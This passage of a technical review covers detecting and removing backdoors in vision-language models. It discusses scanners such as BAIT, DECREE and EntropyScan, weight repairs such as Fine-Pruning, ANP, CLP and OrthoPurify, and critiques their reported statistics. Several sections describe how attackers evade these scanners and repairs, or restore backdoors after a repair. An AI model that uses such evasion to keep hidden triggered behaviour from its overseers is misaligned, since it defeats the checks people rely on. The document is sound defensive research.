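TrojAI researchers extended the idea to visual question answering with TIJO. It targets backdoors that need both an image pattern and a phrase, so it searches for the two together. It searches for the image pattern in an object detector's features instead of in pixels, and it tries every possible answer as the target. On a benchmark of such models, TIJO raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. Trying every answer was feasible only because these older models choose from a fixed list.

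### Why free text makes inversion hard

A modern VLM can output any sequence of words, so the scanner has no list of targets to try and would have to find an unknown trigger and an unknown response at once. Text triggers are also harder to search for than image triggers because words are discrete, so the optimiser can't change them by tiny amounts as it follows the gradient. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the search objective oscillates so severely in language models that the search fails to settle on a trigger or a target.

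Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which legitimately pushes a model towards a positive response. The problem is worse for an assistant that follows instructions. The phrase "answer only with banana" will make almost any VLM say "banana", and a simple inversion method could wrongly flag this as a backdoor.

### BAIT and the search for a planted response

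BAIT, a scanner for text-only models, avoids these problems by looking for the attacker's response and ignoring the trigger. When a model trains repeatedly on the same response, it learns to predict each word of that response from the words before it. Some of this habit remains without the trigger. One of the planted responses in BAIT's tests was "Michael! He is the best!" The scan works as follows:

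1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and append the same token, such as "Michael", to each one as the start of the answer.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts.
3. If one token has a high average, append it and repeat. BAIT keeps several candidates at each step in case the right one narrowly misses first place.
4. Repeat the process for every token in the vocabulary.
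5. Score the resulting sequences by their probabilities, and flag the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

A backdoored model may continue "Michael" with "! He is the best!" after both a question about cooking and one about tax, whereas a clean model would continue it differently after each.

Reese and colleagues describe tests on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, in which BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Five methods that search for a trigger and a response together averaged 0.61. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same averages for 153 models and six types of attack. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so it also worked on three closed models that its developers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

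Other researchers have found attacks that BAIT misses. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it failed to detect models whose backdoor depends on the length of the input, although it raised no false alarms on clean models. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), it missed a jailbroken model whose harmful responses vary with the request, probably because BAIT looks for one fixed text.

This weakness matters for VLMs because only some of the attack goals in *BackdoorVLM* involve a fixed text. Malicious injection does, so BAIT might find it. Concept substitution and perceptual hijack produce varied text, so BAIT would probably miss them. Targeted refusal has a fixed response, but even a clean model may complete "I'm sorry" in much the same way after many prompts, which could cause false alarms. BAIT could run on a VLM if each prompt included an ordinary image, but all the published tests used text-only models, so its error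 rates on VLMs are unknown.

### Scanning the vision encoder

DECREE scans for backdoors in vision encoders, which output features instead of labels or text. Many backdoors leave an encoder oversensitive because it was trained to map every triggered image to the same target. Even a small pattern other than the real trigger can then give unrelated images nearly identical features. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that does this and divides its size by the largest size possible for that encoder's input. If the ratio is below 0.1, the encoder probably contains a backdoor. For a 336 by 336 pixel image, a ratio of 0.1 is equivalent to a solid patch of about 106 by 106 pixels.

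Liu and Zhang claim that BadVision, their encoder attack that hardly changed LLaVA's clean scores, escapes this test. They trained the encoder to respond normally to other patterns that would otherwise bunch its features together. DECREE then gave ratios of 0.220 for the encoder used in LLaVA and 0.498 for the one in MiniGPT-4, both close to the clean encoders' values. It did catch the older BadEncoder attack on both encoders. Raising the threshold above 0.220 would catch one of the BadVision encoders but risk flagging clean ones too. The evidence comes from the attack's own designers and covers only two encoders, but it is enough to show that an encoder can pass DECREE and still have a backdoor.

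*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how often clean models cause false alarms. It tests AMDET, a similar scanner for text encoders, on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders of the kind that CLIP uses to match text with images. AMDET searches for a vector that, when inserted into a sentence, makes the features of all the sentence's words nearly identical. It found such vectors even in OpenAI's official CLIP model, which presumably contains no planted backdoor. To exclude these natural triggers, AMDET checks how the loss changes around each vector, since the loss tends to change more smoothly around planted triggers.

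This filter was only partly successful. AMDET's average precision was 91.9% and its recall was 88.9%, but its errors depended heavily on the type of encoder. We can infer from the published figures that it flagged about 13% of the clean models based on CLIP and LongCLIP and none of those based on SigLIP. A test on SigLIP alone would have made false alarms look very rare. AMDET can't scan a model like LLaVA, because LLaVA doesn't include CLIP's text encoder. But a VLM scanner's false alarms could vary just as much from one architecture to another.

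### EntropyScan, step by step

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their scanner, *EntropyScan*, as the first for finished VLMs. Like BYE, the filter for training data, it measures how widely attention spreads over the image. BYE looks for training images that contain a trigger, whereas EntropyScan uses only clean images and checks whether the whole model has changed. It needs the suspect model's weights, the official base model and 200 clean images, which Ge and colleagues took from COCO.

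1. Run both models on each image. In the first layer of the language model, record the attention that the latest token gives to each image token. Rescale these weights so that they sum to one.
2. Calculate the Tsallis entropy of the weights, and average it over the attention heads and the output tokens. Each model now has one entropy per image.
3. Convert the entropies of both models to z-scores, using the mean and standard deviation of the base model's entropies.
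4. For each image and model, take the absolute distance between the z-score and the base model's median z-score. This is the anomaly score.
5. Calculate the AUC between the suspect model's 200 anomaly scores and the base model's 200. Flag the suspect model if the AUC is at least 0.8.

Tsallis entropy has an adjustable parameter $q$:

$$H_q = \frac{1}{q-1}\Bigl(1 - \sum_{j} p_j^{\,q}\Bigr),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the attention on image token $j$. EntropyScan uses $q=2$, for which the formula becomes $1-\sum_j p_j^2$. If LLaVA spreads its attention evenly over 576 image tokens, the entropy is $1 - 1/576$, or about 0.998. If four tokens share 90% equally and the other 572 share the remaining 10%, it is

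$$1 - 4\times 0.225^2 - 572\times\Bigl(\frac{0.1}{572}\Bigr)^2 \approx 0.797.$$

Ge and colleagues chose this measure because they consider it more sensitive to the many tokens that receive little attention. With $q=2$ it seems less sensitive, since the 572 weak tokens in the example contribute only about 0.00002 to the sum of squares. The measure did work better than Shannon entropy in their tests (average AUC 0.966 versus 0.931), but probably for some other reason.

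Suppose the base model's entropies have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the suspect model's entropy for one image is 0.92. The z-score is −3. If the base model's median z-score is 0.1, the anomaly score is 3.1. An entropy of 0.98 would also give a high score, so EntropyScan reacts to attention that is either unusually spread out or unusually concentrated.

The AUC in the last step is the probability that a random score from the suspect model exceeds a random score from the base model. It compares images, whereas TrojAI's AUC compares models. If the suspect model's scores are 0.8, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 and the base model's are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1, the suspect score is higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs. The AUC is therefore 0.875, and EntropyScan would flag the model.

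The z-scores have practically no effect on the decision, because both models' entropies go through the same shift and scaling, which can't change which of two anomaly scores is larger. Ge and colleagues say that computing z-scores reduces noise from differences between images. Subtracting the base model's entropy for the same image would do that more directly, for the same reason that paired tests are better for comparing accuracy.

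### Results on 192 models

Ge and colleagues tested EntropyScan on 96 backdoored models and 96 matched clean ones. It flagged no clean model, for a precision of 1.000, and its average recall was 0.973. A scan took about 4.4 seconds on four graphics processors. The table compares EntropyScan with activation clustering, which Ge and colleagues adapted to compare a suspect model with its base model. The ImgTrojan attack makes a VLM comply with harmful requests.

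| Attack | Model | Recall, activation clustering | Recall, EntropyScan | AUC, EntropyScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast, wrong name | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.094 | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| Shadowcast, slanted description | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| ImgTrojan, first version | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| ImgTrojan, second version | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| VL-Trojan, four vision encoders | Otter-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

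The VL-Trojan results show little about EntropyScan's advantages, because the older method also detected every VL-Trojan model. Shadowcast is a better test because it has no artificial trigger and affects only one subject. EntropyScan still usually detected it using unrelated COCO photographs.

The overall AUC of 0.966 seems to be an average of the image-level AUCs for individual models. It can't measure how well the scanner separates backdoored models from clean ones. By that measure, a scanner that catches 87.5% of backdoored models without a false alarm must have an AUC of at least 0.875, but the table gives 0.852.

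The printed "F1" values match the arithmetic mean of precision and recall, whereas F1 normally means the harmonic mean. This makes little difference to EntropyScan's results, but activation clustering has an "F1" of 0.500 for the attack where its recall was zero, and the harmonic mean would be zero. The printed values also match accuracy, which may be what Ge and colleagues calculated.

### Poison or just fine-tuning?

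EntropyScan compares the suspect model with a base model that never had the same fine-tuning, so legitimate training could cause the difference it measures. The best evidence against this is that none of the matched clean models reached the threshold of 0.8.

However, results at low poisoning rates suggest the margin may be small. The figures below are for Shadowcast, each averaged over four pairs of subjects.

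| Poisoning rate (%) | ASR (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 16.2 | 0.766 |
| 0.28 | 21.9 | 0.773 |
| 0.57 | 48.8 | 0.836 |
| 0.86 | 73.4 | 0.883 |
| 1.42 | 81.4 | 0.914 |
| 2.85 | 88.3 | 0.930 |
| 4.28 | 95.2 | 1.000 |
| 5.71 | 94.5 | 1.000 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.28%, the attack still works 22% of the time, but the average AUC is below the threshold, so EntropyScan would miss a typical model. Some of that 22% may not be due to the poison, since a clean LLaVA also gives some of the answers that count as successes.

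The first row is more worrying. Its 0.14% poisoning rate means about five poisoned examples among 3,500. Five examples seem unlikely to shift the model's attention on unrelated photographs enough to raise the AUC from 0.5 to 0.766, so fine-tuning itself probably caused most of the rise. If so, clean models may also have AUCs around 0.75, and somewhat heavier clean training could push them over 0.8. Ge and colleagues could settle this by publishing the AUC of each clean model.

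All 192 models were fine-tuned with LoRA for two passes through the data. A checkpoint from an unknown source might have had full fine-tuning, much longer training or training on satellite images, any of which could change first-layer attention without any poisoning. The main tests also cover only three attacks and two fairly old architectures. Ge and colleagues justify using the first layer by its results on the same 96 backdoored models they used to test the method, where it gave the best detection for 80. Accuracy on new models could therefore be lower than the published figures.

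An adaptive attacker can weaken the signal by training the model to keep its attention close to normal. In a test with Shadowcast, this reduced the average AUC from 0.906 to 0.813 and the attack success rate from 0.809 to 0.703. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign of resilience because evading the scanner made the attack less effective. But an average of 0.813 is so close to the threshold that some of these models may well have passed the scan, and an attack that works 70% of the time is still dangerous.

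### How many flagged models would be clean

Backdoored models are probably rare, so even a small false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Finding no false positives among 96 clean models still leaves a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the true rate.

Suppose that someone scans 10,000 downloaded VLMs, of which 1% contain a backdoor. With a recall of 97.3%, EntropyScan flags 97 of the 100 backdoored models. With a false-positive rate of 3%, it also flags 297 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of flagged models that are clean is

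$$\frac{297}{297+97} \approx 75\%.$$

The result depends heavily on how common backdoors are:

| Share of models with a backdoor | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 300 | 97% |
| 1% | 97 | 297 | 75% |
| 10% | 973 | 270 | 22% |

The true false-positive rate could be much lower than 3%. If 1% of all models had a backdoor, about a third of the flagged models would be clean at a rate of 0.5%. Establishing a rate below 0.5% would require testing about 600 clean models with no false alarms. The rate could also be higher than 3%, because that bound applies only to models trained like the 96 in the test. AMDET's false-positive rate over all its clean encoders was about 9%, and at that rate 90% of the flagged models would be clean.

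A pass is more informative in this example, because only three of the 9,606 models that pass would have a backdoor. But this figure assumes that attackers use methods similar to the three methods tested and don't adapt to the scanner.

A user can check the false-positive rate for a particular base model by running EntropyScan on several fine-tuned versions from suppliers they trust. An AUC of 0.83 for a suspect model is unremarkable if the trusted versions score between 0.70 and 0.85, but deserves attention if they all score below 0.6. The best versions for comparison have similar training data and a similar amount of training to the suspect model.

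A flag is a reason to investigate, for example by running BAIT or testing the model on subjects that an attacker might target. If a second scanner had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 94 backdoored models and only nine clean ones among the 394 already flagged. Real scanners' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since unusually heavy fine-tuning could mislead both. When the official base model can do the job almost as well, using it instead may take less work than finding out whether the flagged model has a backdoor.

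## Removing a backdoor from the weights

Someone who needs a suspect model's fine-tuning can try to repair its weights instead of going back to the official base model. A good repair stops the trigger from working and keeps what the model learned from legitimate data. But a repair can also raise the model's clean scores while leaving the backdoor intact, or stop the attack only because the model no longer gives sensible answers to anything.

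Four of the five repairs below come from research on image classifiers. The fifth, OrthoPurify, is for VLMs and dates from October 2026.

### Further fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest repair is to keep training the suspect model on examples that the defender trusts. Clean examples contain no trigger, so the loss doesn't penalise the triggered behaviour. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found that some neurons in backdoored classifiers respond to the trigger but stay inactive on clean inputs. Training changes a neuron's weights only if some input activates it, so clean training leaves these neurons unchanged. In their tests, fine-tuning removed a backdoor from a face-recognition network but only reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5% in a speech-recognition network.

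Whether a backdoor can be removed also depends on how much of the training data was poisoned. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) tested four attacks on an image classifier. Fine-tuning on clean data mostly removed the backdoor at poisoning rates of 10% or more and mostly failed at 5% or less. With a patch trigger and 1% poisoning, it reduced the ASR only from 100% to 99.8%, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.1%. At low rates, the classifier's internal representations of triggered images overlapped with those of clean images, which may make the backdoor harder to remove separately. A repair that works at 10% could therefore fail at the lower rates that a data supplier is more likely to achieve.

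Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy more. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) fine-tuned a classifier whose trigger was a picture blended into the input images. Doubling the learning rate reduced the ASR after fine-tuning from 47.2% to 10.2% and accuracy from 92.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy was 94.8% before fine-tuning.

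Attackers can also prepare for clean fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) places backdoors in the parts of robot-control models that later training hardly changes, and the backdoors usually survive with little loss of normal performance.

### Fine-Pruning

Fine-Pruning removes the inactive neurons before training:

1. Run clean inputs through the model and record the average activation of each neuron in a chosen layer.
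2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs falls by a set amount. Liu and colleagues allowed a fall of 4%.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Pruning alone isn't enough, because an attacker can train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also activate. Removing those neurons damages ordinary performance, but the fine-tuning in the last step can change them because clean inputs activate them.

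In the speech network, Fine-Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 2%, and accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 98.8%. It was less effective on a traffic-sign detector, where the attack still succeeded 28.8% of the time.

### Pruning sensitive neurons and channels

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. Wu and Wang found that such changes can make a backdoored classifier output the attacker's label even when no trigger is present. ANP gives every neuron a mask between 0 and 1 and looks for the masks $m$ that minimise

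$$\alpha L(m\odot w) + (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} L\bigl((m+\delta)\odot w\bigr).$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ is the loss on clean data, and $\delta$ contains the most harmful changes within a budget $\epsilon$. The full version also changes the bias terms. The formula favors networks that are accurate with and without the worst changes, which pushes the masks of sensitive neurons towards zero. ANP then removes the neurons whose masks are below a threshold.

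Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for five of six attacks on an image classifier, using 500 clean images, a perturbation budget of 0.4 and a pruning threshold of 0.2. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points. For the blended-picture attack, ANP removed 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons.

Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) needs no data at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that a channel which detects a small trigger has to amplify small changes in the input. The spectral norm of a channel's weights, $\sigma(W_k)$, limits how much it can amplify them. CLP removes channel $k$ if

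$$\sigma(W_k) > \mu + u\,s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer. If the norms have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, setting $u=3$ removes every channel above 1.3.

On a small image-classification dataset, CLP reduced the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8%, while accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. It took about three seconds on an ordinary processor. Zheng and colleagues recommend a $u$ of 3 to 4 for most networks, but the best value for one architecture was about 9.

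### The older repairs on VLMs

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced OrthoPurify in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* and compared it with these four methods. They backdoored LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B by fine-tuning only the connector on 3,000 examples from COCO or VQAv2. The poisoning rate was usually 10% and sometimes up to 30%.

All six attacks used image triggers and the target phrase "you have been hacked lol". BadNet (a patch), Blended (a faint picture), WaNet (slight warping) and ISSBA (a different hidden pattern in each image) replace the whole answer with the phrase. TrojVLM and VLOOD use a patch and insert the phrase into an otherwise normal answer.

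The table shows some cases where safety and utility diverged. Clean scores are CIDEr for captions and the VQA score for questions.

| Repair | Model, task and attack | ASR (%) | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | LLaVA, captions, BadNet | 99.41 to 98.44 | 121.48 to 134.64 |
| Clean fine-tuning | Qwen3-VL, questions, Blended | 97.46 to 0.20 | 83.56 to 8.66 |
| Fine-Pruning | LLaVA, questions, BadNet | 92.29 to 4.49 | 76.92 to 65.36 |
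| Fine-Pruning | Qwen3-VL, questions, TrojVLM | 100.00 to 99.80 | 83.72 to 86.52 |
| ANP | LLaVA, questions, ISSBA | 99.22 to 0.20 | 66.41 to 17.97 |
| ANP | LLaVA, questions, VLOOD | 99.41 to 99.02 | 70.18 to 0.13 |
| CLP | LLaVA, questions, BadNet | 92.29 to 4.10 | 76.92 to 71.16 |
| CLP | Qwen3-VL, captions, BadNet | 99.80 to 100.00 | 70.92 to 71.23 |

Clean fine-tuning improved LLaVA's CIDEr by 13 points but barely affected the backdoor, so someone who checked only clean scores would have preferred it. A Qwen3-VL model that got almost every question wrong would have looked acceptable based on its ASR alone. In one case, ANP destroyed the model's ability to answer questions but left the backdoor working.

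No older method was reliable across both models. Fine-Pruning came closest, with an ASR below 5% in 8 of the 24 tests, but the attack still succeeded at least half the time in 12 others. On Qwen3-VL, ANP and CLP never reduced the ASR below 93%.

### Were the older methods tuned fairly?

Yang and colleagues say that they gave the older methods enough clean data and computation for a fair comparison. The settings are harder to defend than the amount of data, which seems generous at 1,000 examples for clean fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, compared with 64 for OrthoPurify.

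Yang and colleagues ran ANP with a budget of 0.012, about a thirtieth of the original 0.4. In Wu and Wang's tests, reducing the budget only to 0.1 left an ASR of 65% for the blended picture. A VLM's connector may need a smaller budget than an image classifier, but Yang and colleagues report only one setting. Most of ANP's captioning results for LLaVA are also consistent with a test of 500 images rather than the stated 512, so the methods may not all have been tested under the same conditions.

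They set CLP's $u$ to 1, whereas Zheng and colleagues used 3 or 5. If the norms follow a bell curve, this removes about 16% of the channels, compared with about 0.1% at $u = 3$. The results therefore probably overstate how much CLP reduces clean utility. The lower $u$ doesn't explain why so many backdoors survived, since pruning more channels should generally make survival less likely.

The collapse of Qwen3-VL under clean fine-tuning also looks like a problem with the training run. Yang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrote what the model had learned. But Fine-Pruning ended with the same fine-tuning on the same number of examples, and it scored 85.68 on VQA for the Blended attack, compared with 8.66 for clean fine-tuning. A lower learning rate might well have prevented the collapse. These results show that the older methods can fail badly on VLMs, but not how well each could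 do with careful tuning.

### How OrthoPurify works

OrthoPurify compares the changes that fine-tuning made to the suspect model with the changes that clean fine-tuning would probably have made. It needs the official base weights, the suspect weights and a few clean examples. The repair treats each weight matrix in the connector separately:

1. Calculate the weight update, $\Delta W_{\text{bd}} = W_{\text{bd}} - W_{\text{pre}}$, where $W_{\text{bd}}$ is the suspect matrix and $W_{\text{pre}}$ is the official one.

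2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which splits the update into simple parts:

$$\Delta W_{\text{bd}} = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

For an input $x$, part $i$ of the update adds $\sigma_i (v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$ to the output. The vector $v_i$ is the input pattern that this part responds to, $u_i$ is the direction it adds to the output, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response. OrthoPurify keeps the $k=10$ patterns with the largest $\sigma_i$ as the columns of $V_{\text{bd}}$.

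3. Fine-tune the official model on 64 clean examples for 8 steps, and decompose that update in the same way to get $V_{\text{pb}}$. With 16 examples per step, the model sees each example twice.

4. Find the principal angles $\theta_i$ between the two sets of directions from a second decomposition:

$$V_{\text{bd}}^\top V_{\text{pb}} = P\,\operatorname{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_k)\,Q^\top.$$

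An angle near 0° means that both updates use a direction. An angle near 90° means that only the suspect update does.

5. Collect the directions with angles above 50° in a matrix $D = V_{\text{bd}}P_I$, where $P_I$ contains the columns of $P$ for those angles.

6. Remove these directions from the update:

$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W_{\text{bd}}DD^\top.$$

We can also write the result as $W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{pre}} + \Delta W_{\text{bd}}(I - DD^\top)$. For inputs along the removed directions, the repaired matrix gives the same output as the official one. This undoes any part of the backdoor in those directions, along with any legitimate learning there.

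### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a layer has two inputs. The first represents an object in the photograph and the second represents a trigger. The official and suspect weights are

$$W_{\text{pre}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{bd}}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},$$

so the update is

$$\Delta W_{\text{bd}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are 2 and 0.5. With $k=1$, OrthoPurify keeps only the stronger direction, $v_{\text{bd}}=(0,1)$, which is the trigger input. (With $k=2$, both sets of directions would span the whole plane and every angle would be zero.)

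Suppose that brief clean training produces the update

$$\Delta W_{\text{pb}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.02\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its main direction is $v_{\text{pb}}\approx(0.98,\,0.20)$. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is about 0.20, so the angle is about 79°. This exceeds 50°, and OrthoPurify removes the direction:

$$W_{\text{pur}}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

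An object without the trigger, $(1,0)$, gives an output of $(1.5,0)$ before and after the repair. With the trigger, the input is $(1,1)$, and the repair changes the output from $(1.5,3)$ to $(1.5,1)$. The repair preserves what the layer learned about objects and removes its extra response to the trigger. If 0.2 of the 2 in the update had come from useful training, the repair would have removed that 0.2 too.

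### Evidence that the removed directions matter

Yang and colleagues first compared backdoored LLaVA connectors with one they had trained fully on clean data. Among the five strongest directions, most angles were below 30°, but every attack had one above 70°. The 50° threshold falls in this gap. They call the pattern direction hijacking because the backdoor seems to take over a few directions that clean fine-tuning would have used for the task.

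A real defender has no fully trained clean model, but a briefly trained one seems an adequate substitute. After two training steps, it gave almost the same directions as the fully trained model, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. This is plausible because early training steps point in roughly the right direction, and further steps mainly make the update larger.

In a control experiment with BadNet on LLaVA, the effect of removing three directions depended heavily on which three were removed. Removing the three that OrthoPurify selected left an ASR of 0% and a CIDEr score of 125.85. Removing three directions chosen at random from the strongest ones left an average ASR of 70.7%. Removing the three most similar to clean training left an ASR of 83.8% and lowered CIDEr to 112.67.

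### What OrthoPurify costs in clean utility

OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to 0% in all 24 main tests. The repair took 46 seconds on one graphics card, compared with about 25 minutes for clean fine-tuning on two. Its effect on clean scores was less consistent:

| Attack | LLaVA, CIDEr | Qwen3-VL, CIDEr | LLaVA, VQA score | Qwen3-VL, VQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 121.48 to 125.85 | 70.92 to 71.59 | 76.92 to 77.47 | 84.24 to 79.95 |
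| Blended | 129.98 to 131.79 | 67.86 to 69.95 | 67.84 to 65.49 | 83.56 to 86.00 |
| WaNet | 121.48 to 126.20 | 68.04 to 69.79 | 76.14 to 79.69 | 84.86 to 84.57 |
| ISSBA | 126.74 to 125.12 | 66.01 to 64.94 | 66.41 to 66.80 | 83.07 to 84.77 |
| TrojVLM | 107.66 to 130.08 | 79.20 to 74.06 | 75.42 to 76.69 | 83.72 to 81.25 |
| VLOOD | 117.36 to 121.84 | 24.97 to 25.03 | 70.18 to 61.39 | 85.29 to 84.57 |

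The average VQA score fell by only about 0.8 points, but the score fell by 8.8 points for LLaVA with VLOOD and by 4.3 points for Qwen3-VL with BadNet. If each VQA score comes from 512 questions, the larger fall has an unpaired 95% interval of roughly 3 to 15 points and is unlikely to be chance, even as the worst of 12 results. The smaller fall could be chance, since its interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 9. A question-by-question comparison would probably narrow both intervals. For LLaVA with VLOOD, Fine-Pruning also reduced the ASR to 0% and kept a higher VQA score of 64.32.

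Yang and colleagues also repaired four models that had never seen any poison:

| Unpoisoned model | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CIDEr | 125.23 | 133.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | CIDEr | 67.61 | 70.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQA score | 71.03 | 66.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VQA score | 84.24 | 85.87 |

LLaVA's CIDEr score rose by almost 8 points even though there was no backdoor to remove. The smaller gains on backdoored models are therefore weak evidence that the repair restored performance lost to the poison. Undoing part of the fine-tuning may just have changed caption style or reduced overfitting. LLaVA's 4.1-point fall in question answering also casts doubt on the claim that the repair causes "negligible degradation" on clean models, though a fall of that size could be due to chance.

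OrthoPurify found directions to remove in all four unpoisoned models. A direction above 50° therefore doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, and the method can't replace a scanner.

The choice of clean examples also affects how much utility the model loses. When the brief training used Flickr30k photographs instead of COCO, the ASR for BadNet was still 0%, but LLaVA's CIDEr score fell to 111.80 instead of rising to 125.85. The defender should use examples that closely match the model's intended task.

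The published comparison omits the obvious alternative of discarding the suspect connector and training the official one on the defender's own clean data. If the rest of the model is trustworthy, as Yang and colleagues assume, the resulting model would contain no planted backdoor. OrthoPurify is worthwhile only if it preserves more useful learning than this retraining would produce, which probably depends on how much clean data the defender has.

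### What an ASR of 0% can establish

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the true ASR is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Yang and colleagues report using 512 test images per setting, and the captioning results for OrthoPurify and the undefended models fit this number. For example, an ASR of 99.41% is 509 out of 512. With zero successes in 512 tests, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or roughly 60 successes in 10,000 triggered inputs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a success.

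Another gap is that the scoring rule counts an attack as successful only if the output contains the complete target phrase, so a garbled version would count as a success for the defence. Yang and colleagues show some normal captions for triggered images after the repair, but the main results don't measure how accurate such outputs are.

The tests also cover a narrow range of attacks. All the attacks plant fixed phrases, so the tests don't show whether OrthoPurify can remove concept substitution or a jailbreak. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 10%, although clean fine-tuning failed on image classifiers when rates were low. The paper is recent, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The code is public, so other researchers can test lower rates and different attack goals.

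### Backdoors outside the connector

OrthoPurify can process any weight matrix for which an official version exists. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all 7.06 billion parameters of LLaVA, the repair reduced the ASR from 100% to 0% for both attacks they tried. CIDEr rose from 131.23 to 133.40 for BadNet and from 128.45 to 134.47 for TrojVLM. They report only captioning results for these models, so the effect on question answering is unknown. On the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, with only the connector fine-tuned, repairing the model backdoored with BadNet lowered CIDEr from 62.57 to 55.01.

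The repair was less complete on BadVision, the attack by Liu and Zhang that changes only the vision encoder. The ASR fell from 96.88% to 6.84%, while CIDEr rose slightly, from 121.09 to 123.12. Yang and colleagues describe the remaining ASR as close to the false activation rate of 2.73%. If both rates come from 512 images, they represent 35 and 14 cases. That difference is unlikely to be chance, so a small part of the backdoor probably survived.

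### Adaptive attackers and traces that remain

An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can train the backdoor to stay close to the directions that clean fine-tuning uses. In tests with BadNet on LLaVA, this usually got past OrthoPurify's default threshold and left the attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced the ASR to 0%. When attackers pushed their updates even closer to clean training, the backdoor stopped working without any repair. These results seem to come from only 128 images, so a measured ASR of 0% could reflect a true rate of up to 2.3%.

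A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell if the default threshold has failed, so Yang and colleagues suggest lowering it as far as clean performance allows. In their tests, CIDEr at 20° ranged from 8 points below the unrepaired model's score to 5 points above it.

A repair that stops the known trigger may still leave traces that make the backdoor easy to restore. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained repaired image classifiers on 1,000 examples, only a few of which contained the trigger. This quickly restored the backdoor after every practical repair they tested, including ANP, whereas classifiers that had never been backdoored kept a low ASR. They also found image changes that could reactivate some backdoors without retraining.

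The exception was a repair that fine-tuned the model on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger. The ASR then stayed low even after the retraining. Investigators who know a VLM's trigger could try the same approach, though it might not protect against a second trigger they haven't found.

OrthoPurify may leave fewer traces of a backdoor than pruning. When Yang and colleagues retrained repaired LLaVA models on poisoned data, those repaired with Fine-Pruning or CLP regained a high ASR after as few as 50 examples. The ASR of models repaired with OrthoPurify rose much more slowly.

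### Accepting a repaired model

1. Keep an unaltered copy of the suspect model, isolated from users. Comparing it with the repaired model shows what the repair changed. If a matched clean model or a similar reference is available, comparing that with the repaired model shows how much damage remains from the poison and the repair together.

2. Repeat all the utility tests on both copies, including those for individual subjects, refusals and long answers. The questions should also cover tasks that the repair data didn't. The evaluator can then apply a non-inferiority margin chosen before the repair.

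3. Test every known trigger on the unrepaired model first. If a trigger no longer works there, because of a different prompt or image size for example, an ASR of 0% on the repaired model is meaningless. If it does work, run the same inputs through the repaired model, and check that its answers are correct as well as free of the attacker's text.

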